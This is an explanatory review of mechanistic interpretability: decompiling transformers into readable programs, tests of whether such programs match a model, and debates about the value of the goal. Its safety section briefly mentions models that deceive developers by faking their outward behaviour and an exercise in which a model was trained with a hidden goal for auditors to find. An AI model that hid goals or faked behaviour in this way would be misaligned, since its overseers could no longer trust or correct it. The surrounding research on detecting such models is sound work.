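A slightly longer program checks brackets nested up to four deep. It averages the tokens to get the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. After three opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The difference between the first two is 2/5, which is twice the marker's share, so two brackets are still open. The program allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are open. Comparing the difference with the marker's share avoids the mistakes that Gao and colleagues'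 bracket-averaging model made in long lists, because a longer text reduces both by the same factor.

The decompiled sorting program is much clearer than the 300-line one. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, it has to write them in ascending order. At each step it attends to the numbers larger than the one it just wrote, and most strongly to the smallest of them. A function then picks the number with the largest share of attention. If no larger number remains, the program stops. The researchers couldn't match the function to a named rule, so they worked out what it does from examples of its inputs and outputs.

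Whether decompilation worked depended on how well the model handled longer inputs. Huang and colleagues trained the models on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. The table counts the tasks, where a formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, such as correctly nested brackets:

| Type of task | Model handled longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Model did not | Of these, decompiled |
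|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This fits an earlier conjecture from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if a short program for the task exists in a restricted form of RASP. Huang and colleagues add evidence that such models often contain a short program, and that the others rely on something more complicated.

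Part of the pattern may come from the test. A program has to match the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so if the model fails on long inputs, the program has to reproduce its mistakes. When the researchers required a match only at the lengths used in training, they could decompile some of these models. They still could not decompile others, even at lengths where those models gave the right answers.

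Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be a simple RASP program, because its training text contains so much grammar and knowledge of the world. They hope that language models contain short programs for particular tasks. Induction heads are an encouraging example, but Llama3-8B's method for subtraction is less encouraging because it uses many narrow rules.

### Python for attention heads

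In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) worked on real language models but tried to convert only part of each. They looked for short programs that could compute a head's attention shares, the weight it gives to each earlier token.

Hayes and colleagues recorded each head's attention weights on sentences from TinyStories, then gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of the largest ones and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the weights from the text alone. Claude then saw the function's best and worst predictions and revised it once. The summary for one GPT-2 head includes a sentence in which Lily says "He followed me everywhere!" with a smile. Almost every token in that sentence puts at least 97% of its attention weight on itself, so a good function for this head could be very short.

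The researchers did this for all 1,664 heads in four models (the smallest GPT-2, BERT, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B) at a cost of about $150. This was much faster than the work of Redwood Research's team, which had traced the roles of 26 heads in one type of sentence largely by hand, but the programs explain less about each head.

To score a program, Hayes and colleagues took the smaller of the real and predicted weights for each pair of tokens, added these up, and divided by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a head at "his" puts 94% of its weight on "John" and 6% on other tokens, while the program puts all of it on "John". The score is 0.94/1.06, or 0.89.

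For 96% of GPT-2's heads, a program Claude had written for a different head fitted better than the one it had written for that head. Using the best program from the whole collection for each head raised GPT-2's average score from 0.46 to 0.61 according to the paper's appendix, though the main text gives the higher figure as 0.69. With so many programs to choose from, some will fit partly by luck. But there is less room for luck than in Nguyen's work, which picked a new rule for every prediction, because here each head has to keep the same program for every sentence.

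BERT was the hardest to imitate. It reads text in both directions, so each head can attend to more tokens. The researchers then replaced heads in the other three models, starting with those whose programs fitted best. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity on simple stories rose by as little as 16%, which adds about 0.15 to the loss.

They compared this with two alternatives. Giving each head a randomly chosen program of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been changed. This is an easy baseline to beat, because a head that attends to the wrong places adds misleading information to the residual stream. The second alternative was to delete the heads. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion did more damage than the programs did, whatever share of the heads the researchers changed in their tests. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until they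 had changed about a quarter of the heads.

The likely reason is that many heads give nearly all their weight to the first token, whatever the text, a pattern called an attention sink. A head that always copies from the same place contributes very little, so a program can easily imitate it, but removing the head would also change little. The researchers first replaced the heads that programs matched best, and many of those were heads of this kind.

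The same problem affects their results on six multiple-choice tests of science and everyday reasoning. Accuracy held up with 30 to 40% of heads replaced, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that their programs almost completely capture what those heads do. That seems too strong for two of the models. In GPT-2, deleting heads preserved accuracy about as well as replacing them until around half were gone, and in TinyLlama until around a third were. If a test gives the same result with a program as with no head at all, it can't show that the program does what the head did. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence, because the programs did better than deletion on that measure.

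Even a perfect program for a head would replace only its attention shares. The information the head copies would still come from the network's value matrices, and every MLP layer would stay the same. In the smallest GPT-2, the query and key matrices for a quarter of the heads contain about 3.5 million of the model's 124 million weights, or 3%, far fewer than the MLP layers contain.

Some of the replacement code also depends on trained networks. The programs can call spaCy, a software library that identifies parts of speech and grammatical relations. Its English parser learned to do this from examples. A function with the rule "attend to the subject of the verb" is easy to read, but the parser's weights do the difficult part, which is finding the subject.

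The following table leaves out RASP and Tracr, since both start from code that a person has written. In the last row, the share is for the 16% result:

| Method | Model | Task | Share turned into code | What was left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set weights | InceptionV1 | Detecting curves | One circuit of about 50,000 weights | Colours and textures, and the rest of the network |
| Transformer Programs | Small transformers with restricted parts | Seven algorithmic tasks, and labelling names in news | All the attention and MLP layers | The final table of learned weights, and any network trained without the restrictions |
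| MIPS | Small recurrent networks | 62 tasks on lists of numbers | The whole network, for 32 tasks | The other 30 tasks, and transformers |
| D-RASP | Small transformers like GPT-2 | 28 algorithms and formal languages | The whole network, for 17 tasks, with at least 90% agreement | The other 11 tasks, and named rules for some functions |
| Python for attention heads | GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B | Predicting simple stories | The attention shares of 25% of heads | What those heads copy, the other heads and all MLP layers |

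## How to tell whether an explicit program matches the model

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. Nobody can try every input, so researchers use partial tests. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they can compare the program's answers with the model's on a sample of inputs, put the program into the running model, remove from the model whatever the explanation leaves out, predict new mistakes the model will make, or prove a result for all inputs.

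### Agreement on a sample

The easiest test is to run the program and the model on the same texts and count how often they agree. This catches many bad programs, but it can't distinguish Nanda's clock network from the program (a + b) % 113, which almost always gives the same answer by a different method.

The sample can also be misleading. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried to find out what single neurons in BERT's last layer represent by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to detect those about what a song means. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it seemed to detect historical events, or sentences that start with a date. In novels, its top sentences were about people taking things out of bags and pockets.

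Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. Both found one in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences, so the patterns were real. But they also both found one in 82% of the sets for random directions in the activations. The neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction resemble each other. Each collection of text also covers only a narrow part of English. Researchers often label the features of sparse autoencoders in the same way, by reading the passages that activate them most, so they need to check those labels on other kinds of text.

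An explicit program that agrees with a model on sample inputs can disagree with it on nearly identical ones. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched small image-recognition networks for circuits that gave nearly the same scores as the whole network on sample images. The scores remained close on every slightly altered version of those images for only 19% of the circuits for handwritten digits and 46.5% of those for small photographs.

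### What a small rise in loss can hide

A stronger test is to replace part of the running model with the program meant to explain it. If the program is wrong, later layers receive the wrong numbers and the predictions should get worse. When Hayes and colleagues replaced a quarter of the attention heads this way, perplexity rose by as little as 16%.

That sounds small, and it adds only ln 1.16, or 0.15, to the loss. To see how much ability this could represent, suppose the loss was 3.0 before the replacement, and that loss follows the 2020 scaling law, in which it is proportional to N^−0.076 for a model with N weights. The size of an ordinary model with a loss of 3.15, relative to the original, is then:

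(3.00 / 3.15)^(1/0.076) ≈ 0.53

On these assumptions, the replacement harms performance as much as switching to a model about half the size. This is only an illustration, because the starting loss of 3.0 is made up, and the law describes models trained from scratch on plenty of web text, while Hayes and colleagues measured perplexity on simple stories.

The average loss also doesn't show which predictions got worse. A rise of 0.15 could mean that every prediction became slightly worse, or that 95% of predictions stayed the same and the correct token became 20 times less probable in the other 5%, since 5% of ln 20 is about 0.15. A program could lose a rarely needed skill, such as subtraction, and the average would hardly change.

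Percentages can make a program's added loss look smaller than it is. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, so a program that raises the model's loss from 3.0 to 3.15 keeps 98% of the model's advantage over guessing. Yet a model with half as many weights could also have a loss of 3.15.

Researchers can also test the match by changing a single value. If a program has a variable for the state containing Dallas, setting it to California should change the program's answer in the same way that changing the matching activations changed Claude's. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a general theory of when an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network.

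Even a substitution that works as predicted can be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how changing activations along a chosen direction can have the expected effect by switching on a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

### Removing what the explanation leaves out

An explanation also implies that the rest of the network doesn't matter for the task. Researchers test this by ablating everything outside the circuit, but they have to choose the replacement values.

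Suppose a part outputs 9 for half of all texts and 11 for the other half, and the difference is irrelevant to the task. Later layers have adapted to values near 10. Setting the part's output to zero would disrupt them, which would make the part appear to matter even though its information doesn't. Setting the output to its average, 10, avoids most of this disruption but uses a value the part never produces. Resampling replaces the output with the part's output on a randomly chosen text, so the value is always realistic but unrelated to the text the model is reading.

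The score can depend on which text the averages come from. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary and John sentences would probably have scored below 87% if they had used averages from unrelated text instead of similar sentences.

Hadad and colleagues compared circuits found by setting the rest of the network to zero with circuits found by setting it to its average values. They then tested both kinds more strictly, letting the rest of the network take any values it could have across a range of images. For photographs, 46% of the circuits found with zeros passed, compared with 33% of those found with averages. For a set of images called TaxiNet, the figures were 57% and 63%. Neither method was reliably better, and many circuits of both kinds matched the network only for the particular values the researchers had put in.

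### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to apply resampling to a whole explanation. The explanation must specify which parts of the model matter and what property of the text each one represents. A program then replaces each of those parts' activations with one from a different text, chosen at random from those that share the property. Parts that supposedly don't matter can get their activations from any text. If the explanation is right, the model should predict as well as before.

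In a simple account of induction heads, the key at "sat" in "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" records only that the previous token was "cat". If this is right, we can replace that key with the one at "slept" in "My cat slept all day", and the head should still find the position of "sat" and copy that word. Far more replacements are allowed if the key depends only on the previous token than if it depends on the whole sentence, so more precise explanations face a harder test.

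Redwood Research tested the simple account of induction heads, in which a head finds an earlier copy of the current token and copies the token that followed it. The test used a two-layer transformer without MLP layers, on web text where repetition was likely to be helpful. The account recovered only 35% of the model's performance. The researchers then revised it so that the head could match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and its queries and values could use more of the first layer's output. They also added a special rule for three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. The revised account recovered 86%. So induction heads do copy what came next, but the simple account leaves out much of what determines which token they copy.

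The team also explained a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, using three claims about its attention heads. Testing two of the claims together gave 88% or 84%, depending on the pair, but testing all three gave 72%. In comments on the post, a team member described the results for GPT-2's Mary and John circuit as mediocre. Another commenter tried a version of the test on the clock explanation of modular addition and found that the explanation held up quite well.

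Causal scrubbing can still pass a wrong explanation. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't distinguish a part that detects one from a part that detects the other. It can also overrate an incomplete explanation. For example, GPT-2's negative name movers lower the score of the correct name, so scrambling them improves the prediction. If an explanation leaves out both these and a part that helps the prediction, the improvement from scrambling the first can cancel out the damage from scrambling the second.

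It is also hard to know what a score of 50% means, because the explanation might be basically wrong or mostly right with several small gaps. A few months after the research, one of the researchers admitted having been wrong to think they understood these scores, and suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail.

### Predicting mistakes

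Some explanations have already passed a test of this kind. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted their model's mistakes with long nested lists, and Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that a second mention of "Mary" would lead GPT-2 to make errors.

The more surprising a correct prediction is, the stronger the evidence that the program matches the model. Long lists are generally difficult for small models, so someone who had never seen the circuit might have guessed that they would cause mistakes. An unmatched bracket in a comment also caused a mistake, and the prediction that it would is better evidence because few people would have thought to try it.

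A correct prediction supports only the part of the explanation that it came from. The test with the second "Mary" would give the same result for any model that avoids repeated names, whether it uses 26 attention heads or five. An explanation could also predict one mistake correctly and miss many others.

### Proofs about a network

A proof covers inputs that nobody has thought to test, but it has to be about the network itself. Michaud and colleagues proved that their Python program adds binary numbers correctly, but that proof doesn't show that the network the program came from always does.

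Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of how networks work to prove how accurate the networks are. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

The head attends most to the largest number and copies it. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. Given the numbers 41, 40, 12 and 5, the head therefore puts about 77% of its weight on 41 and nearly all the rest on 40.

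One way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ sequences, or about 17 million, which gives the exact figure without requiring any understanding of the network. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention averages the values it reads. If neither 7 nor 23 alone can stop the network from correctly outputting 41, a mixture of the two can't either. So to cover the sequence 7, 23, 41, 12, we can check simpler ones such as 7, 7, 41, 12 and 23, 23, 41, 12.

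Gross and colleagues' shortest proofs used the whole explanation. Instead of calculating how all the parts interact, these proofs assumed the worst about whatever the explanation didn't cover. The table shows one of the better ones, with the average guarantee over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
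| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Better understanding made the proofs shorter, by a factor of about 67 million between the first row and the last. But the guarantees became weaker because the explanation was only approximately true. Some of the short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of just 0.0003%. Some proofs assumed that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. Among those of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted this assumption better. The strength of the guarantee can therefore measure how faithful an explanation is.

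A proof guarantees only what its theorem states. The largest of four numbers is easy to define, but nobody has an exact definition of good English. Someone could instead prove a limit on a language model's loss, but only for a precisely specified collection of texts.

The method is hard to scale up because the allowances for small errors add up. Suppose 10,000 parts of a network each differ from the explanation by +1 or −1 at random. The total error will usually be around 100 because most of the differences cancel, but a proof has to allow for 10,000 unless it shows why they cancel. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the attention head's matrices separately, the worst possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

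They studied only one-layer networks and left larger models with MLP layers to future work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge any explanation of a network's mechanism and cites two later studies that use them.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit agrees with its network, rather than that the network is accurate. They join the two into one larger network with a shared input. Existing verification software then calculates limits on how far apart the two outputs can be for a whole range of images. For handwritten digits, circuits that passed this test had about 16 neurons on average, compared with 13 for circuits found by sampling, and each took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second. The researchers say verification software is still limited for state-of-the-art models.

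### How hard it is to find a circuit

Researchers have to find a circuit before they can test it, and there are far too many candidates to try them all. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which can form 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

A toy network described by Hadad and colleagues shows why removing one part at a time doesn't solve this. It has two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and six parts:

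| Part | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | b |
| 2 and 3 | a |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1, otherwise 0 |
| 6 | always 0 |

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its six parts output 1. Parts 2 and 3 cancel, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network's output is always b. A search that removes one part at a time can remove part 6 without changing any outputs, but removing any one of the other five then changes some. The search therefore stops with five parts, although part 1 alone would be enough.

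Parts 2 and 4 together also give b for every input. Two circuits with no parts in common therefore match the network perfectly, so even exact agreement doesn't identify a single correct explanation.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many versions of circuit finding are intractable for multilayer perceptrons. Unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false, no method can solve these problems quickly for every network. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always make them easier.

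One of the easy, less ambitious problems is to find a working circuit with at least one part whose removal would break it. A method can add parts in a fixed order and use binary search to find a point where the circuit starts to work. For 144 heads this takes about eight tests, but the circuit may still contain many useless heads.

The hardness results probably matter less for trained networks than they first seem to. They rule out a fast method that works for every possible network, including networks that training would never produce. Researchers have found useful circuits with methods that offer no such guarantee. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the network, instead of doubling with each one. It estimates which places affect which others, which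 is easier than finding the smallest faithful circuit. An explicit program doesn't need to be as small as possible, as long as people can read it.

But nobody has proved that trained networks are easy cases either. Someone who finds a working circuit usually can't tell whether there is a smaller one, or a very different one that works equally well. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* describes statistical tests of six published circuits. For two of these circuits, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

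### Comparing two networks

If two networks run the same program, an explanation of one also explains the other. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) introduced a way to check whether two networks run the same program without knowing what that program is. It counts two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

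To test whether two models run the same program, researchers can first make variants of each by changing parts that don't affect the task. Each variant should still run the same program as its original. They then check whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or the other model. The score is 0 if its own variant is always closer, which suggests that the programs are different, and 1 if each is closer about half the time.

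Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks whose programs they knew. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned the programs into transformers and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks with the same program had high scores. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. All the networks gave the right answer at least 96% of the time, so comparing their answers would have revealed little about the differences between their programs.

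The method also worked fairly well on language models. Earlier studies had found that two families of models, GPT-2 and Pythia, use different circuits to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A Pythia model with 160 million weights matched one with 2.8 billion, so researchers could study this behaviour in the smaller model.

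Sun and Toneva then compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it names a word's part of speech. The score was 0.48 over all tokens. It was higher for closing brackets and for punctuation at the end of a sentence, which depend mostly on grammar, but not for articles or prepositions. GPT-2 may therefore make some of its next-word predictions by much the same process it uses to name parts of speech, a simpler task that would be easier to study. The score doesn't identify that process, and researchers can't make the variants until they know which parts of the model they can safely change.

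## Why writing the program is called a scientific goal, and who doubts it

GPT-3 already writes English, so an explicit program that did the same would add no new ability. Nanda called writing such a program a profound scientific accomplishment but said little about why. Other people have given fuller reasons, from curiosity to the fear of losing control of AI, and these reasons do not all require the same program.

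### Curiosity and new knowledge

Olah gave the simplest reason in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. By then neural networks could classify images and translate text, and nobody knew how to program either ability directly. He said that if an alien organism with these abilities landed on Earth, biologists would fight each other for the chance to study it. He thought people would be just as eager to take apart a mysterious binary that turned up on the internet.

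The comparison would be weaker if every network solved problems in its own way, because an explanation of one network would then not apply to any other. Olah finds it remarkable that image networks with different designs and training data form many of the same features and even the same circuits. Language models fit this pattern less well. GPT-2 and Pythia, for example, seem to complete the sentence about Mary and John by different methods.

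Olah also hopes people could learn from what networks have discovered. He describes a "microscope AI", which would help people understand the world better instead of acting in it or giving advice. He finds the idea beautiful but thinks it is harder to achieve than the alternatives and probably less competitive.

Something like this has happened in chess. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 about a study in which Lisa Schut, Been Kim and others at DeepMind looked for problems that AlphaZero could solve and grandmasters couldn't. They used these problems to teach the grandmasters, some of them former world champions, a concept AlphaZero had developed. The grandmasters said afterwards they felt they had learned something. Nanda knew of no other case in which people had extracted superhuman knowledge from a network, and he said this one took a lot of work.

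Lucius Bushnaq, who later worked on splitting weights into simple parts, has proposed a practical test of whether researchers understand the algorithms in language models. He expects them to find algorithms that nobody knew before, and says they will know they understand these because they could then write a language model in Python, with no training, that does a decent job. The program would be evidence of understanding rather than the goal itself, and a "decent" one could write worse English than GPT-3.

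Bushnaq thinks writing the program is possible because GPT-3 works on text outside its training data. A polynomial with 175 billion coefficients, fitted to the same data, would fail on new text, so he concludes that GPT-3's algorithm must be much simpler than its number of weights suggests. He grants that part of GPT-3 stores facts, but he considers that part easy to understand because researchers can treat it like a hard disk. He also thinks researchers have been looking at the wrong units, and he compares asking what a single neuron means to asking whether a transistor in a laptop is the one for the web browser.

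His argument makes it likely that a description shorter than the weights exists, but it doesn't show that a person could read it, since even a very short program can be hard to understand. And most of the algorithms researchers have recovered so far are ones they could recognise. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, jokes that the discovery of induction heads puts the field on track to reinvent the pattern-matching tools that programmers already use to search text.

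Segerie also worries that achieving the goal might speed up AI development dangerously, because someone who could write the equivalent of a future GPT in ordinary code could improve its parts one by one with ordinary tools. Bushnaq shares some of this concern, though he disagrees with Segerie about nearly everything else here.

### Safety

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known safety argument for understanding how language models work in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He contrasts the models with a food delivery app, which lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another.

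Amodei traces many of the risks of AI to this lack of understanding of how models work. Developers can't rule out that a model will deceive them, because a deceptive model would fake its outward behaviour. They can find the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions only by trying them. Lenders can't use such models for mortgage decisions that the law requires them to explain.

He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal most of a model's problems. He said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027. He also feared that extremely capable AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready.

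Amodei's case needs much less than an explicit program, just as a doctor can find a tumour on an MRI scan without knowing how the brain produces a sentence. Anthropic tested this by training a model to have a hidden goal and asking several teams to find it. Most succeeded, and none had to understand the whole model. According to Nanda, one team that could use sparse autoencoders won so easily that its member in New York finished before his colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work.

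In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using neural networks to discover algorithms and knowledge, then putting these into ordinary programs that come with a mathematical proof of safety. People, with help from AI, would specify what the program must and must not do. AI systems would write the code and the proof, and the hardware would run only code that had a proof. A proof is easy to check even when it was very hard to find, so people wouldn't need to trust the AI that wrote it.

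Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the most powerful systems in use will generally not be neural networks, because the workings of language models look too messy to verify. An AI system could write the code that replaces them directly, or the code could be converted automatically from a trained network. MIPS, which turned small recurrent networks into Python, is a modest example of such conversion.

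Their plan depends on an exact specification. They point out that it is easy to state formally that nobody may log in to a computer without valid credentials. But nobody can state formally what makes English good. A proof might therefore show that an explicit program never reveals a password, but not that its sentences make sense.

Some people doubt that proofs would be possible even with a specification. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the view that it is most likely impossible to prove anything non-trivial about an extremely complex system. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that people needed a "gargantuan effort" to prove one small operating system correct, but they expect AI to make such work routine. Even if AI does, someone still has to produce the program before it can be proved correct.

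### Whether an unreadable model can be a theory

Linguists have wanted something like an explicit program since the 1950s. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) recounts how Noam Chomsky, in his early book *Syntactic Structures*, set them the task of constructing a "device that generates" the grammatical sentences of a language. The sentences did not have to make sense.

Chomsky didn't think statistics could help with this. His example was "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which English speakers accepted as grammatical although they had almost certainly never seen it before. A method that only counts word sequences can't distinguish it from the same words in a random order, because the count is zero for both. This objection doesn't rule out GPT-3, which is also a statistical model but applies what it has learned from one sentence to others.

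Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, argues that the models have bypassed Chomsky's whole programme. They learned grammar by predicting text, without the principles that Chomsky's followers had worked out, and he argues that this undermines strong claims that much of grammar is innate. He also holds that a trained model is itself a theory of language, in an unfamiliar form.

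He explains this with gravity. Suppose a physicist doesn't know whether the force between two objects falls off with their distance r or with its square. One formula covers both possibilities:

F = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

If the measurements fit best when α is near 1, the force follows 1/r, and if they fit best when α is near 0, it follows 1/r². Fitting a number can therefore amount to choosing between theories. The physicist could also have written the formula like this:

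F = (α × (r − 1) + 1) / log((eʳ)ʳ)

The denominator is a roundabout way of writing r², so both formulas always give the same force. But it now takes some work to see what α = 0 means. Piantadosi asks us to imagine billions of tangled numbers in place of this one formula. It would be hard to tell what is going on, he says, "even though the theory is certainly in there".

The physicist can interpret α because she wrote down both candidate laws before she took any measurements, an advantage that this comparison obscures. Nobody wrote down the candidates from which training selected GPT-3, and possibly none of them would look like a law to a person. Piantadosi concedes that researchers don't deeply understand these models' representations. He compares this to when people knew that lemons cured scurvy but not why.

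Chomsky's defenders think this concession goes too far. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) argues that a scientific theory must provide explanations that people can interpret, not just predictions. It says we can learn roughly as much about human language from language models as we can about bird flight from aeroplanes. It also points out that children become fluent after hearing several orders of magnitude less language than these models read. *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition* (Katzir, 2023) also rejects Piantadosi's claim that the models are better theories than those of Chomsky's tradition.

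An explicit version of GPT-3 would satisfy the demand for an interpretable explanation. But it would explain one way to produce English, which may not be how people do it, and it wouldn't show how a child learns from so little data. Kodner and colleagues' objections on these points would remain however well anyone understood the weights.

Futrell and Mahowald take a middle position in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025). They think it is short-sighted to dismiss language models as general pattern approximators, because the models learn nontrivial parts of linguistic structure. They also oppose throwing out decades of linguistic theory just because engineers didn't need it.

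This is the most useful position for someone who wants to write the program, because linguistic categories are among the few things a researcher already knows to look for in a network. Piantadosi himself cites work that found that language models contain tree structures very similar to the ones human annotators draw for the same sentences.

In 2025 the argument turned to whether linguists should compete with the models directly. According to Ramchand (2025), the linguist Chesi wants his colleagues to make their theories precise enough to compare with language models on a standard dataset. Hao (2025), in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, replies that the field's crisis has little to do with rigour and more to do with its limited social ambitions. The result of any such contest would depend heavily on what was scored. The English Resource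 Grammar, for example, would predict the next word terribly but describe the structure of a sentence well.

### Too complex to explain

Dan Hendrycks, who has criticised mechanistic interpretability for years, doubts that a readable account of a large model exists. He and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that AI models are complex systems like the weather, which scientists don't predict by following every molecule. They also compare models with people, who often can't explain why they picked one parking space over the next, because too many small influences went into the choice. They call it an assumption that AI reasoning consists of steps a person could grasp.

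Researchers friendlier to mechanistic interpretability describe it in similar terms. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says that a belief in human-understandable descriptions guides the field, and that the field has no agreed formal definition of one.

In their most concrete argument, Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph were enough to explain the model, they say, the model could probably have been far smaller.

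They are surely right that nobody could explain the program in a paragraph. Nobody can explain Linux in a paragraph either, but programmers still work on it because they can understand one part at a time.

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Leo Gao of OpenAI, raised a version of the objection that is harder to answer. Even if a person only has to answer particular questions about a model and can look up the details for each one, they can't be certain of an answer without showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overrides it, and that requires considering all the details again. The commenter's examples were parts that take over when others fail, like GPT-2's backup name movers, and parts that work against the rest, like its negative name movers.

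Programmers reduce this problem by deciding in advance which parts of a program can affect which others, so someone reading one well-written function can usually ignore the rest of the code. A transformer has few boundaries between its parts, because every layer reads from the same residual stream and adds to it. Someone translating GPT-3 would therefore have to translate each part correctly and also find or create boundaries that let people read the parts separately.

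Hendrycks and Hiscott also warn that a shorter description will leave out rare cases, which are often where the risks are. Hand-written grammars list rare cases, as the English Resource Grammar does with "He arrived a hero", so an explicit program could include them but would be longer. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules for recognising a pedestrian existed, the problem would have been solved ages ago. This isn't conclusive, because people can overlook even a simple rule, but the failure to find simple rules for English after decades of work is some evidence that there are none.

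They propose instead to study patterns across many neurons and adjust those patterns directly, for example to make a model more honest. They note that a model often behaves much the same after researchers remove whole layers, and they take this to suggest that the separate parts matter less than how they are organised. Their approach may help with safety, but it wouldn't produce a program.

### The bitter lesson

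In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) based his warning on the history of AI. Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding into programs for chess, Go, speech and vision. This helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but general methods of search and learning worked better as computing got cheaper. When a program based on massive search beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, most computer-chess researchers were dismayed, because they had been trying to use human knowledge of the game.

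Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He thinks people should stop looking for simple ways to think about them, and should build into AI systems only the methods that can discover this complexity.

As advice on building a capable system, this fits the history of hand-written English programs very well. But someone who studies a trained network isn't building anything into it, because the learning has already happened. Sutton says, for example, that early vision researchers looked for edges in images, and that modern networks have discarded such ideas. Programmers did stop writing edge detectors, but InceptionV1 learned them in training, and Olah's team found them feeding its curve detectors. So looking for edges was a poor way to build a vision system, but it partly described how a trained one works.

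Sutton's claim about complexity is a stronger reason to doubt the explicit program. GPT-3 is finite, so there is a limit to what anyone would have to read, but that may still be far more than people can manage. The program would also go out of date. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue that any agent is so much simpler than the world that its approximations need constant updating. GPT-3's fixed weights also go out of date, but training a new model is much easier than revising a program of that size by hand.

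### The ambitious and the pragmatic programmes

Nanda himself no longer expects to see the problem solved. In the 2025 interview he said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". Olah's work on image networks and his own explanation of the network that does clock arithmetic had made him hope that researchers could push such methods very far, but large models turned out to be too messy. He doesn't see a realistic way to understand one well enough to guarantee that it isn't deceiving anyone, and he doesn't think any other method can give that guarantee.

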